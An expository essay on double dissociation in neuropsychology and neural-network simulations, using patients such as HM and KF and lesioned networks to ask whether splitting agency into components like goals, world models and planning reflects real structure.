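# Double dissociation as a test of whether a proposed split of agency is real

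## What it means to split agency, and what the test asks

Agency is the capacity to pursue an outcome and act to bring it about. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers apply the word to people, animals and some software, and many of them hold that it names several capacities. Double dissociation is a pattern of evidence that neuropsychologists use to decide whether two mental abilities are distinct. They look for one patient who has lost the first ability but kept the second, and another with the reverse pattern. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955. Like "memory" and "language" in neuropsychology, the word "agency" may cover one capacity or several separable ones.

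Driving to an address with a route planner is a modest example of agency, and it shows what splitting agency into parts would involve. The driver supplies the goal by entering a destination. A stored map serves as the world model, a representation of what the surroundings contain and what leads where. A search procedure does the planning by finding a route through the map, and the driver acts by steering the car along it. Each of these four parts can change while the others stay the same. The driver can enter a different address without changing the map. A new bridge can make the map out of date without affecting the search procedure. A flat tyre can stop the car even though the planned route is correct.

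To split agency is to claim that the word names two or more things that can vary separately, called the components of the split. Published lists of components differ. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* lists five: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Someone who splits agency claims more than that it comes in degrees. If agency were a single quantity, like height, a good enough measure would let us rank any two systems by it. On Dung's account, one system may be more agentic in some respects and another system in others, and then it may make no sense to ask which has more agency overall.

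Writers split concepts because everyday words are often too vague for a theory. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that can serve in its place for some purpose. One vague concept may need more than one replacement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement on Carnap, he divided confirmation into two concepts, one for evidence that makes a hypothesis probable and one for evidence that only makes it more probable than it was. The concept of heat also needed dividing. Fenby (1987), in *Heat*, reports that for a century or so before the 1750s, scientists used thermometers widely without a clear idea of what the instruments measured. The chemist Joseph Black, in *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry*, published in 1803 after his death, accused his predecessors of confusing the quantity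 of heat in a body with its strength or intensity, which is temperature. Melting ice takes in roughly enough heat to warm the same mass of water by 140 degrees Fahrenheit, yet gets no warmer. Temperature can also rise without heat coming in from outside. Still water can cool several degrees below freezing and stay liquid, and if someone then shakes it, part of it freezes and its temperature jumps to the freezing point. Having two concepts helped physics a great deal, but Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, stresses that a vague concept has no single correct replacement, only replacements that suit a given purpose more or less well. A division of the word "agency" could therefore be useful without settling whether anything inside an agent divides the same way.

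### Single and double dissociation

A single dissociation is a case in which one ability is impaired and another is intact. For example, a route planner with a corrupted map gives wrong answers about which roads connect, but its search still finds the shortest route through whatever map it receives. A double dissociation adds a case with the opposite pattern, such as a planner with a correct map and a faulty search.

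| | Answers about which roads connect | Shortest route through the map supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a corrupted map | Impaired | Spared |
| Planner with a faulty search | Spared | Impaired |

Either row alone is a single dissociation, and the two together make a double dissociation. The argument needs all four cells. The psychologist Saul Sternberg explains why in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (2001), for a closely related kind of experiment in which a researcher varies two factors and records two measures. With only the top row, the good search score could mean that the search escaped damage or that the score was too insensitive to register it. The bottom row removes that doubt, because the same score drops there. It also shows that the search can fail while the map survives. The good map score in the bottom row is informative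 only because the fault was serious enough to spoil the search, since a fault too slight to affect anything would also have left the map score intact.

The claim that an ability was spared needs its own evidence. The usual statistical tests start from the assumption that a factor has no effect, so an ability will tend to look spared in a small or noisy experiment. Sternberg advises stating how large a change the experiment could have detected, and not concluding that nothing changed merely because the data were too imprecise to show a change.

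The choice of measure can also hide a dissociation. If the right-hand column had recorded whether the car arrived, both planners might have failed, since a perfect search through a wrong map gives a wrong route. When one process works on material that another supplies, Sternberg recommends measuring the operation rather than the material. This matters for agency because its supposed components depend on one another. Planning uses the world model, and action carries out the plan, so a low score on a task that needs all of them does little to show which one failed.

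Sternberg is nonetheless doubtful about the many double dissociations reported in neuropsychology, because they come from a different method. Sternberg's own experiments break down the process by which a person or animal performs a single task. Neuropsychologists typically compare two tasks, such as remembering sounds and remembering pictures, and each task involves many processes. Before concluding that patients who fail different tests have damage to different parts of the mind, a researcher needs a theory of how people perform each test, and Sternberg thinks the dissociation supports such a theory weakly at most. Sternberg also requires factors that change how well a part works without adding, removing or replacing any part, a condition that brain damage may well violate.

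Researchers can create the damaged cases themselves in artificial neural networks. A network turns an input into an output through long lists of numbers, called its internal activity. In ablation, the nearest counterpart of a brain lesion, a researcher removes part of the network or sets it to zero and then sees what the network can no longer do. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers that pushes the activity in one direction) to the internal activity to change the network's behaviour. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some quantity from the internal activity, such as the distance left to the destination in a network that plans routes.

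Ablation and steering change the network, whereas a probe only reads from it. A successful probe shows that the network carries some information, but not that this information plays a part in producing its behaviour. Sternberg points out that brain recordings have the same limit, since activity may rise and fall with a task even if the brain does not need it to perform the task. Lesions avoid this particular problem because the researcher sees what happens to performance when the tissue is gone.

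### Three things that "real" can mean

People who find a double dissociation often conclude that the split is real. Calling a split real can mean making any of three different claims. This way of dividing them is not standard, though each claim has a precedent.

It can mean that the components could exist apart in some possible system. Descartes used "real distinction" in roughly this way for mind and body. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes* explains that two things are really distinct in his sense if each could exist without the other, even if they never do. Route planning easily meets this standard. A paper atlas is a map without a search procedure, and a search procedure can run on any set of points and links, whether or not they stand for roads. But the existence of atlases doesn't show how a particular navigator works. A taxi driver's knowledge of the streets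 might be inseparable from the habit of driving them.

A stronger claim is that the components are separate parts inside a given system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) described such a view of the human mind, called faculty psychology. It holds that explaining mental life requires supposing many fundamentally different kinds of mechanism, several of which usually work together to produce a piece of behaviour. Good performance does not establish that such parts exist. An ordinary route planner keeps its map in a file and its search in a program. An engineer could instead work out every route in advance and store the results in a table that lists the turn to take at each junction for each destination. The driver would hear the same directions, but that planner would have no part that is the map or the search, and it is hard to say what damage would spoil one and spare the other.

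The remaining claim is that an intervention can change each component without changing the other, whatever the components turn out to be. Sternberg defines two parts of a process as modules if and only if each can change without the other. The evidence is a pair of factors, one that affects only the first part and one that affects only the second. Modules in this sense need not be places in the brain. Sternberg distinguishes functional modules, inferred from behaviour, from neural modules, inferred from brain measurements, and leaves open whether either kind implies the other. Sternberg also acknowledges that the method cannot identify a process as a module if nobody has found a way to change it, so a failed search for separate effects is weaker evidence than a successful one.

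One of these claims can be true of a split when the others are false. An intervention can change a body's temperature without changing its quantity of heat, or the reverse, as the melting ice and the supercooled water show. But the two aren't in different parts of the ice, and no body has one without the other. Two meshed gears are the opposite case. They are separate pieces of metal, and each could exist without the other, but inside the machine neither can turn alone.

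Much of the disagreement about splitting agency comes from confusing these claims with one another. Suppose one writer describes a system with a world model and no goals, and concludes that agency can be split. Another finds that the same cells in an animal's brain serve both its goals and its world model, and concludes that agency can't be split. The two may not be contradicting each other, because the first is describing what systems are possible and the second is describing how one brain is built. A drug could even change what that same animal pursues without changing what it knows about its surroundings.

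A double dissociation between two patients most directly supports the claim that two abilities can exist apart, since each patient has one ability without the other. Neuropsychologists have usually also wanted to draw a conclusion about the parts of an undamaged mind, which requires assumptions about how damage works and how alike the patients' minds were before it.

### Two disputes

Researchers have long disagreed about whether that further step is sound. Defenders of the test treat double dissociation as a leading tool for finding the separate parts of the mind. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater denies that, as an abstract principle, it can reliably uncover cognitive structure. He thinks researchers should judge each finding from patients on its merits, alongside other experiments and computational models. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reaches a similar conclusion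 using a simple electrical system with known parts. Damage to the system typically produced double dissociations that did not match those parts.

The other dispute is about agency, and it would remain even if everyone trusted the test. Dung argues that no single property can explain everything people use the notion of agency to explain, and therefore describes agency along five dimensions. This argument, much in Carnap's spirit, rests on the usefulness of the description, so it could succeed even if no brain or program had five parts matching those dimensions. On the opposing view, agency is one pattern in the behaviour of a whole system.

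Whether double dissociation is a good test and whether agency divides are separate questions. Someone who distrusts the test may still hold that agency divides, because engineers can build a system with a map but no destination, or because the concept is more useful when divided. It is also possible to trust the test but doubt the split, after looking for the two opposite cases in agents and finding only one.

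## The view that double dissociation reveals separate parts

The reasoning behind double dissociation is older than the term. In *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) trace it to the physician Bouillaud, who argued in 1825 that two activities are functionally separate if damage can disrupt each without the other. They credit Teuber with the first clear working definition, 130 years later. Teuber wanted to know which areas of the brain do what, and later researchers used the test to look for the parts of the mind.

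### Teuber's argument from sight and touch

Damage to both temporal lobes, the regions at the sides of the brain, makes it hard to tell things apart by sight. The philosopher Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), explains why Teuber did not conclude from this that the lobes are specifically visual. Even if a patient with temporal damage can still tell shapes apart by touch but not by sight, the lobes might serve both senses, with damage affecting sight more easily.

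Teuber took this possibility seriously because of the psychologist Karl Lashley's work on rats. Lashley reported in 1930 that damage to more than 15 per cent of a rat's cortex, wherever it lay, seriously disturbed the habit of running a complex maze, while damage to as much as 50 per cent left the habit of running a simpler maze unaffected. A rat with 30 per cent damage would run the simple maze but fail the complex one, and someone who saw only that rat could easily conclude that different areas handle the two mazes. On Lashley's account, the same tissue could serve both, and the more complex task failed first.

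Teuber's remedy was to look for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who fails by touch but succeeds by sight. Each of the four results then plays a different role in the argument.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Patient A, with temporal damage, fails by sight | Sight depends on an area that includes the site of A's damage |
| Patient A succeeds by touch | Touch does not depend on that site, unless touch is merely hardier |
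| Patient B, with damage elsewhere, fails by touch | Touch is not merely hardier |
| Patient B succeeds by sight | The area for sight does not extend to the site of B's damage |

Together the results suggest that sight and touch each depend on an area that the other does not use. They do not show that the temporal lobes deal only with sight. Teuber had no evidence about whether these lobes also help people tell patterns of sound apart, and a double dissociation between sight and touch could not provide it.

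### The memory patients HM and KF

From the 1960s, researchers in the new field of cognitive neuropsychology studied patients to learn how an undamaged mind processes information. Two of the field's best-known patients had opposite memory disorders.

Henry Molaison, known as HM, had severe epilepsy, and a surgeon treated it by removing parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. The seizures eased. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, HM could afterwards keep information in mind for about 30 seconds but could not turn it into a lasting memory. His digit span, the longest string of digits he could repeat immediately, was normal, at six digits forwards and five backwards. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* describes a 1957 report in which all eight patients who had lost hippocampal tissue on both sides had a similar, severe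 memory deficit.

HM's case fitted the model of memory that most psychologists then accepted. In that model, information enters a short-term store and can reach long-term memory only from there. Long-term storage therefore needs everything that short-term memory needs, plus something else, which HM's surgeon had apparently removed.

A severe head injury had damaged KF's left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, and when he heard two digits he could repeat only the first. He had similar trouble with letters and words. Yet he scored normally on a test of learning pairs of words. If everything he learned had to pass through a store that could barely hold one digit, he should have learned almost nothing. When the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington first described the case to her colleague Tim Shallice, he told her that it was theoretically impossible. *Verbal Working Memory as Emergent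 from Language Comprehension and Production* points out that KF also failed recognition tests that required no spoken answer, so his trouble was not only in speaking.

KF's case counted against the old model even without HM's. Caramazza and Coltheart, in *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on* (2006), stress that a single patient can refute a theory by showing a pattern the theory rules out. But KF's case alone would have been consistent with a different single-system theory, in which repeating digits demands more of one general memory than learning does. HM's case makes that theory hard to believe, because he could repeat digits normally but had lost the ability to learn new events. Davies concludes that the two cases shifted support towards a model with a route into long-term memory that bypasses the store used to repeat digits. That store handles spoken words and digits, so the cases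 do not show that every kind of short-term memory is separate from long-term memory.

A patient known as GR upset a theory of reading in much the same way. Psychologists believed that readers must turn print into sound before they can understand it. After a missile wound to the left side of the brain, GR read "daughter" aloud as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". "Hangman" sounds nothing like "guilty" but is close in meaning, so GR must have understood the word some other way. When the researcher John Marshall first heard of such errors, he also called them impossible. Defenders of the method value cases like these because the patients' behaviour contradicted the researchers' own beliefs.

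Critics have replied that patients like KF are too rare to support a general theory, or that they have subtle language problems that their examiners missed. But KF's pattern has recurred in other patients. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* describes JB, a secretary who, after an operation on a brain tumour, could repeat only two or three items but had normal long-term memory for words. *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients* (Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues, 2025) reports nine more people with poor memory spans. Of the eight who took a test of long-term verbal memory, seven recognised the material normally after a delay.

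The nine also did well on tests of understanding and producing single words, though two named 18 pictures out of 20, one short of the test's normal range. Bormann and colleagues compared them with HS, who named only 10. HS repeated 39 of 60 lists of digits correctly, against an average of 24 for the nine and 55 for healthy people, but one of the nine came close to HS's score. Bormann and colleagues call their result unequivocal evidence that short-term and long-term memory are independent. That is too strong, because HS was impaired on both sides of the comparison, and the study mainly contrasted short-term memory with processing words rather than with learning new material.

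Three critics, Majerus, Cowan and Oberauer, think short-term memory consists of activated long-term memory plus a mechanism for order or attention that could be damaged on its own. Bormann (2026), in *Both dissociations need to be considered*, answers that this might explain the nine but not HS, who understood and produced words far worse than they did yet repeated longer lists. Logie (2026), in *The status and interpretation of neuropsychological evidence*, adds that nobody had claimed that patients with poor spans don't use long-term knowledge of words. Bormann's reply and Teuber's argument about touch both rely on the point that an explanation that covers one patient may fail when it also has to cover the opposite case.

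### What the inference assumes

HM and KF both had brain damage, but the conclusion drawn from their cases is about undamaged brains. The psychologist Alfonso Caramazza set out the assumptions behind this inference in the 1980s, and Max Coltheart later restated them. Davies discusses three of them: modularity, subtractivity and universality.

Modularity is the assumption that the mind consists of somewhat independent components. Coltheart accepts Fodor's stricter definition of a module, but he and Caramazza agree that the method can work with this weaker one. Without such components, an injury could not remove one and leave the rest, and a patient's losses would show only how a single system degrades. The components must also occupy sufficiently different places in the brain, an assumption that Fischer-Baum and Campana list separately as anatomical modularity in *Neuroplasticity and the logic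 of cognitive neuropsychology* (2017). Coltheart concedes that if each module were spread across the whole brain, almost any injury would affect very many of them, and studying patients would never reveal the divisions.

Subtractivity is the assumption that damage can remove or impair components but cannot add new ones. If KF's brain had built a new way of learning after the injury, his performance would show how the rebuilt system worked, and in everyone else long-term storage might still pass through the short-term store. Ordinary recovery need not violate the assumption, because a patient who finds a way around a lost ability may be using intact components in a new way.

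Brain scans show that people whose stroke damaged a left-hemisphere area important for reading often have more activity in the matching area on the right when they read. Fischer-Baum and Campana point out that the right side may have taken over the same function, or that the patient may be relying on a weaker route that was there all along. The mind has not gained a new kind of component in either case. To refute subtractivity, a researcher would have to show that the reorganised brain performs different cognitive functions, which is much harder than showing that activity has moved.

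Universality is the assumption that the people compared had the same mental design before their injuries. Without it, HM's long-term memory might always have depended on a short-term store while KF's never did. Each man's results would then fit his own design, and the combined results would not describe anyone's mind. Comparisons between kinds of agent are especially prone to this problem. A person and a chess program never shared a design, so a difference in their abilities does not show what either would lose through damage.

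Researchers need to assume universality because brain-damaged patients vary so much. They once treated Broca's aphasia, a disorder of speech and grammar, as the result of a single defect, but then found patients who had trouble producing grammatical sentences but not understanding them, and others with the reverse problem. Among those who had trouble producing sentences, some misused small words such as "the" but kept their word endings, while others did the opposite. Caramazza and Coltheart calculate that a system with *n* components and *m* connections, each of which can be intact or impaired, can break down in 2^(*n*+*m*) patterns, which is over a million for ten of each. Researchers are therefore very unlikely to find two patients with exactly the same damage, and they can combine results from different patients only if those patients started out alike.

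Some researchers reject one or more of these assumptions. Shallice himself argued in 2015 that people's mental designs differ in important ways even before injury. Coltheart (2017), in *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology*, argues that all of Caramazza's assumptions remain defensible. The usual defence is a practical one, and Fischer-Baum and Campana say the best support for the assumptions is that theories based on patients have agreed with other kinds of evidence. McGeer (2007), in *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology*, objects that researchers already rely on the assumptions when they interpret patients' behaviour, so this behaviour cannot also test them. McGeer wants to test them with evidence from the brain instead.

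Agreement with other evidence partly answers this objection. Experiments on healthy people do not depend on subtractivity, so subtractivity gains real support when those experiments lead to the same theory as studies of patients. Universality gains less support, because researchers already assume it when they average results across healthy people.

### An inference to the best explanation

Even if all the assumptions hold, a double dissociation in a system with separate components strictly implies only that each task uses at least one component that the other does not (Stone and Davies 1993, *Cognitive Neuropsychology and the Philosophy of Mind*). The two tasks could share all their other components.

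Reading aloud shows how much two doubly dissociated abilities might share. One patient, W.B., read 85 per cent of familiar words correctly but none of 20 invented words such as "vib". Another, M.P., could read invented words but pronounced "pint" to rhyme with "hint". Coltheart explains the two cases by proposing two routes from print to speech, one that looks up whole words and one that converts letters to sounds by rule. In Coltheart's computer model, both routes start from the same units for recognising letters and end in the same system for producing speech sounds. Planning and having goals could likewise doubly dissociate in some agent and still rely on mostly the same machinery.

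Teuber had said that researchers needed double dissociation for "conclusive proof" that an area had a specific function. Davies thinks this is wrong if "conclusive proof" means a logical guarantee, and notes that the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz made the same point in 1968. In 1989, Weiskrantz called double dissociation "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that."

Davies describes the reasoning as inference to the best explanation, in which researchers favour whichever available explanation best accounts for a finding, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease from symptoms. A double dissociation is useful because it makes some rival explanations less plausible. If a patient loses two abilities together, the reason may be that separate components lie side by side in the brain. If a patient loses only one, the task that tests it may be harder. Neither explanation easily covers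 two patients with opposite losses. Other explanations might, since some double dissociations without a crossover can still be resource artefacts, and artificial networks with no matching parts can also produce the pattern. Davies accepts these possibilities but argues that they do not undermine the method, because no scientific theory follows logically from the evidence for it.

On this account a double dissociation can be strong evidence or weak evidence, depending on how probable it would be under each theory. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Take the odds to be the probability that two tasks have separate systems divided by the probability that they share one. Then

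odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of a double dissociation if the systems are separate, divided by its chance if the tasks share a system. If the ratio is greater than one, a double dissociation favours separate systems. But a single system can still be more probable if other evidence favours it strongly enough.

An explanation's probability matters, but so does how much understanding it would give if it were true. Davies takes this distinction from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who contrasts the likeliest explanation with the "loveliest". A theory that explains both patients' reading errors and how fast healthy people read has an advantage over one designed to fit a single pair of patients.

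### Why the place of the damage matters

Teuber required the two patients to have damage in different places because he was asking whether two functions depend on different areas of the brain. Cognitive neuropsychologists dropped this requirement because they were drawing conclusions about the mind. Their usual definition is based only on the patients' performance.

Coltheart goes further and holds that no facts about brain activity could confirm or refute a theory of how the mind processes information. A theory that two tasks use separate modules does not imply that the modules lie in different places, so on Coltheart's view, a scan showing activity in different places during the two tasks does not support the theory. Davies replies that the theory does not imply a double dissociation by itself either. It needs added assumptions about how injuries affect the brain, which cognitive neuropsychologists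 make whenever they draw conclusions from patients. If an added assumption can make patients' behaviour relevant to the theory, another can make the location of the damage relevant too.

Davies shows how this could work with an imaginary brain that has only two locations. A single system would be spread over both. Two systems might each be spread over both locations, or each might have its own, and Davies treats these two arrangements as equally probable. The table gives the chance of a double dissociation in each case, using figures Davies made up for illustration.

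| | One system | Two systems, both spread out | Two systems, each in its own place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients damaged in different places | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Patients damaged in the same place | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

If nobody knows where the damage is, the two rows are equally probable. The chance of a double dissociation with two systems is then the average of the four figures in the last two columns, 0.0255. With one system it is 0.001, so the likelihood ratio is 25.5. If scans show damage in different places, only the top row applies. The chance with two systems rises to 0.0505, and the ratio to 50.5. A researcher who initially thought one system 100 times more probable than two would still think it about four times more probable after the behavioural result, and about twice as probable after also learning where the damage was.

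The gain depends on the two systems being in the same places in both patients. If the places were as likely to be swapped as not from one person to the next, the ratio would fall back to 25.5 and the scans would add nothing. There is some evidence that short-term memory is in a consistent place. KF and JB both had damage in or near the left parietal lobe, and Bormann and colleagues found that their participants' lesions overlapped most in the lower part of that lobe and the neighbouring upper temporal area. HM's surgery was in the medial temporal lobes, so he and KF also meet Teuber's stricter definition.

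## The view that double dissociation can mislead

A double dissociation is strong evidence for separate systems only if a single system would rarely produce one. Critics have therefore looked for single systems that produce double dissociations. They began with everyday cases, then moved on to circuits and artificial networks, whose design they knew and which they could damage however they chose.

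### Blisters, allergies and substitutes

Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines two athletes. One has blisters on the hand from practising the javelin too hard, and the other has blisters in slightly different places from putting the shot. The first can hardly throw the javelin but puts the shot almost as well as before, and the second has the opposite problem. The two events use almost the same muscles and differ only in how hard they press on each patch of skin, but an observer who could see only the javelins and shots in flight might infer two throwing systems.

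The two tasks might also share every component except one small one each. Damage to either one can abolish one task and leave the other intact, so even an extreme dissociation does not show how much of the underlying system is separate. Similarly, one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, though people digest both foods with the same system.

In Chater's most awkward example for double dissociation, an uninjured person uses the same limbs for both tasks. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit each require the legs and the right hand. Someone who injures that hand can still pick fruit with the left hand but cannot write with it, while someone who injures both legs can write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. The tasks doubly dissociate only because an injured person can compensate in different ways for each.

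Defenders of double dissociation can easily accept the allergy example, since Stone and Davies had already concluded that a double dissociation implies only that each task has an unshared component. The blister example is harder to accommodate, because each patch of skin plays some part in both events. Researchers can look for substitutes, and a thorough examiner would notice the chair.

### A circuit and a drawing network

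*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, which Chater wrote with Giorgio Ganis, applies the inference to a computer memory circuit with seven logic gates. When its control signal is on, the circuit repeats each 0 or 1 as it arrives, a task Chater and Ganis call repetition. When the signal is off, the circuit ignores new input and keeps producing the last value it received, which they call rehearsal.

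They cut each wire in turn and gave the gates various faults, such as an output stuck at 1. Five lesions abolished only repetition, nine abolished only rehearsal, and 16 abolished both. Half of the circuit lets input in or shuts it out, the other half holds the current value in a loop, and both tasks use both halves. Someone who saw only the lesion results would probably infer, wrongly, that the circuit had one component for repetition, another for rehearsal and a switch to choose between them. The results even count against the correct description, because damage to either half ought to spoil both tasks.

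The inference fails because a faulty gate can compute a different function, rather than just doing its old job less well. A working AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. A damaged one can turn into any of the 16 possible two-input gates, and two faults that make the same number of its outputs wrong can affect the whole circuit very differently. It is debatable whether such a gate is an impaired component or a new one, so the example also casts doubt on the subtractivity assumption.

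An obvious objection is that every gate matters in so small a circuit. Shallice had made a similar objection to early network simulations. He held that a simulated lesion threatens the inference only if no single unit has much influence on the output and if nobody has picked the damaged units specially to produce the result. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, designed a network to meet both conditions. It draws spirals and loops by repeatedly applying the equation

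*x*(*n*+1) = λ · *x*(*n*) · (1 − *x*(*n*−1)).

Each new value depends on the previous two. Plotting each value against the one before it gives a spiral if λ is below 2 and a loop if λ is above 2. The network does this calculation with large groups of units, so no unit matters more than its neighbours.

Suppose the network uses a λ of 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. Damage that destroys more excitatory than inhibitory connections weakens the feedback and might multiply λ by 0.95. The setting for loops then falls to about 1.95, and the network can draw only spirals. Damage that multiplies λ by 1.05 raises the setting for spirals to about 2.05, and the network can draw only loops. Each damaged network loses the ability the other keeps because the damage shifted the same global setting in opposite directions. A chemical imbalance in a brain might have a similar effect.

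Ganis and Chater admit that one such network does not show that many brain-like networks would behave this way. They also suggest checking whether people can perform two dissociated tasks at once. If they can, a single network of this kind is an unlikely explanation, because Ganis and Chater's network cannot draw a loop and a spiral at the same time.

### Plaut's reading network

In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) used a network that learned its task to model a double dissociation seen in real patients. Patient PW could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones, while patient CAV could read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete ones. The usual inference would be that the mind has separate systems for concrete and abstract words.

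The network came from Plaut and Shallice's *Deep dyslexia* (1993), and Bullinaria describes its layout in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. Thirty-two units for letters sent activity through ten hidden units to 98 units for features of meaning, and then through ten more hidden units to 61 units for speech sounds. Ten "clean-up" units worked with the meaning units to turn a rough pattern into the nearest meaning the network had learned, and another ten did the same for sounds. Training continued until the letters of each of 40 words produced the right meaning and pronunciation.

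In this network a concrete word had more features of meaning than an abstract word. These richer patterns gave the clean-up units more to work with, so concrete words relied more on clean-up and abstract words relied more on the direct path from the letters. Plaut removed connections in two places:

| Connections removed | Words mainly lost | Patient with that pattern |
|---|---|---|
| From the letter units to the hidden units | Abstract | PW |
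| To the clean-up units for meaning | Concrete | CAV |

Every word used both sets of connections, and neither set was a system for concrete words or for abstract ones.

Bullinaria sees little disagreement here, because the two places contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of word, and people differ only over whether to call them modules. A defender could add that the double dissociation correctly revealed two parts of the network that do different work. But a researcher who had seen only PW and CAV would have given those parts the wrong names. A double dissociation between planning and having goals could mislead in the same way: it could reveal two parts of an agent, neither of which is the planner or the store of goals.

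Plaut also found that when he damaged connections at random, a lesion to either pathway could produce either deficit. The table above therefore gives only the main tendency, as Malharin and Magnuson (2023) stress in *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network*. This finding is harder to answer, because two patients with damage in the same place could have opposite losses, and their double dissociation would not even show that the network had two parts.

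Malharin and Magnuson looked for the same effect in a simpler network, which linked speech sounds directly to meanings. They trained ten versions of it on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, then removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections in copies of each. Damage to the connections between sounds and meanings produced double dissociations at every level of severity. Damage to the connections among the meaning units produced deficits only for concrete words. The second result offers the defenders some support, and Malharin and Magnuson describe it as a partial modularity that emerged in the network.

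### The tails of a bell curve

If random damage to one pathway can produce opposite deficits, published pairs of patients with such deficits might be flukes. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, tested this idea with a network that formed the plurals and past tenses of 2,626 one-syllable English words. All the words passed through the same 200 hidden units. Juola and Plunkett damaged one trained network 1,065 times, each time removing a different random 3 per cent of its connections.

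Although every lesion was equally severe, the scores for regular verbs formed a skewed bell curve. Most lesions did moderate harm, while a few did very little and a few did a great deal. Scores for different kinds of word were only loosely correlated. Some lesions therefore harmed performance on regular verbs much more than on irregular nouns, and others did the reverse. Someone who compared one network of each kind would find a double dissociation.

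Juola and Plunkett suspect that the patients who appear in journals are the odd ones, since most people with head injuries do not have an interesting collection of symptoms. Suppose, for example, that each of two opposite patterns occurs by chance in one patient out of 1,000. Two patients chosen at random would form a double dissociation about twice in a million tries. But researchers who examined 1,000 patients would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one patient with each pattern. The likelihood ratio for a double dissociation therefore depends on how many patients the researchers examined to find it.

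Some details of the simulation exaggerate the effect. The network learned only 26 irregular nouns and got 20 of them right before the damage, so losing one noun lowered that score by five percentage points. Juola and Plunkett also deliberately chose the stage of training at which the network performed worst, because they expected it to be most sensitive to damage then. But small numbers cannot fully explain the effect, because regular nouns and regular verbs also dissociated, and both were numerous.

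When the same split keeps appearing in new patients, it probably reflects structure rather than chance. Juola and Plunkett say that random damage could separate any two groups of words, including groups nobody would think of as a kind, so it is unlikely to keep producing the same split. KF, JB and others showed the same pattern and had damage in roughly the same area, which is hard to attribute to chance. Juola and Plunkett's argument is strongest against a split that rests on one striking pair of cases.

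Plunkett and Bandelow point out that training had made different regions of earlier networks specialise, so damaging a chosen region had predictable effects. In their own single-route network, double dissociations arose from random variation instead. Because these mechanisms differ, a reply to an objection based on one need not answer an objection based on the other.

### Larger networks

Chater himself helped develop the main reply to these simulations. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 16 hidden units on 256 patterns, of which 224 followed a main rule and 32 a less frequent one. Removing a single unit or connection could produce a striking dissociation in either direction.

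| Damage | Errors on the main rule | Errors on the less frequent rule |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| A different hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| A different connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The network had twice as many hidden units as it needed, but it still depended far too heavily on a few of them. None of those few had an identifiable function of its own, such as handling one of the two rules.

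Bullinaria explains why size makes a difference. An output unit adds up the signals it receives from all the hidden units. If one signal is larger than the total, because others partly cancel it, then removing that signal can reverse the answer. Bullinaria therefore measures the ratio

contribution ratio = signal from one hidden unit ÷ total signal reaching the output.

Many of these ratios were well above one in a network with 30 hidden units, but very few were in a network with 100. Bullinaria estimates that a network may need tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before such artefacts disappear.

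When regular and irregular items are equally frequent, damage to a network large enough to avoid artefacts can make it lose the irregular items and keep the regular ones, but not the reverse. During training, regular items change the connections in the same direction and so reinforce one another, while the changes for irregular items partly cancel out. The network learns the regular items sooner, and its answers to them end up further from the point at which they would become wrong. Damage moves all the answers towards that point, and the irregular items reach it first. In 1995 Bullinaria and Chater concluded that, without modules, a network of this size can show only single dissociations.

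By this standard Plaut's network looks small, with ten units in each hidden layer. That may be why random lesions to one pathway could produce either deficit. The difference between the two pathways is less likely to be an artefact of size, because it follows from how much each kind of word depends on clean-up. Juola and Plunkett's network is harder to judge, because it had 200 hidden units but more than 3,000 word forms to learn.

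Bullinaria found some of the limits of this reply. A network can keep its irregular items longer if they occur often enough in training. In one simulation, irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones, so frequency protected the irregular items while regularity protected the others. Removing hidden units and removing connections then affected the two groups at different rates, and particular amounts of damage produced a full crossover. Bullinaria had to balance the factors carefully to get this result, but a similar balance might arise naturally in language, since rare irregular words tend to become regular or fall out of use, leaving mostly common ones.

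Some single systems don't work like these networks. The loops and spirals came from a network with feedback in which no unit was special. Damage to different places in the visual cortex can cause blindness in different parts of the visual field, although the cortex is a continuous map with no natural border between modules. Bullinaria accepts double dissociations of this kind and denies only that they appear in fully distributed networks without some special balance of factors.

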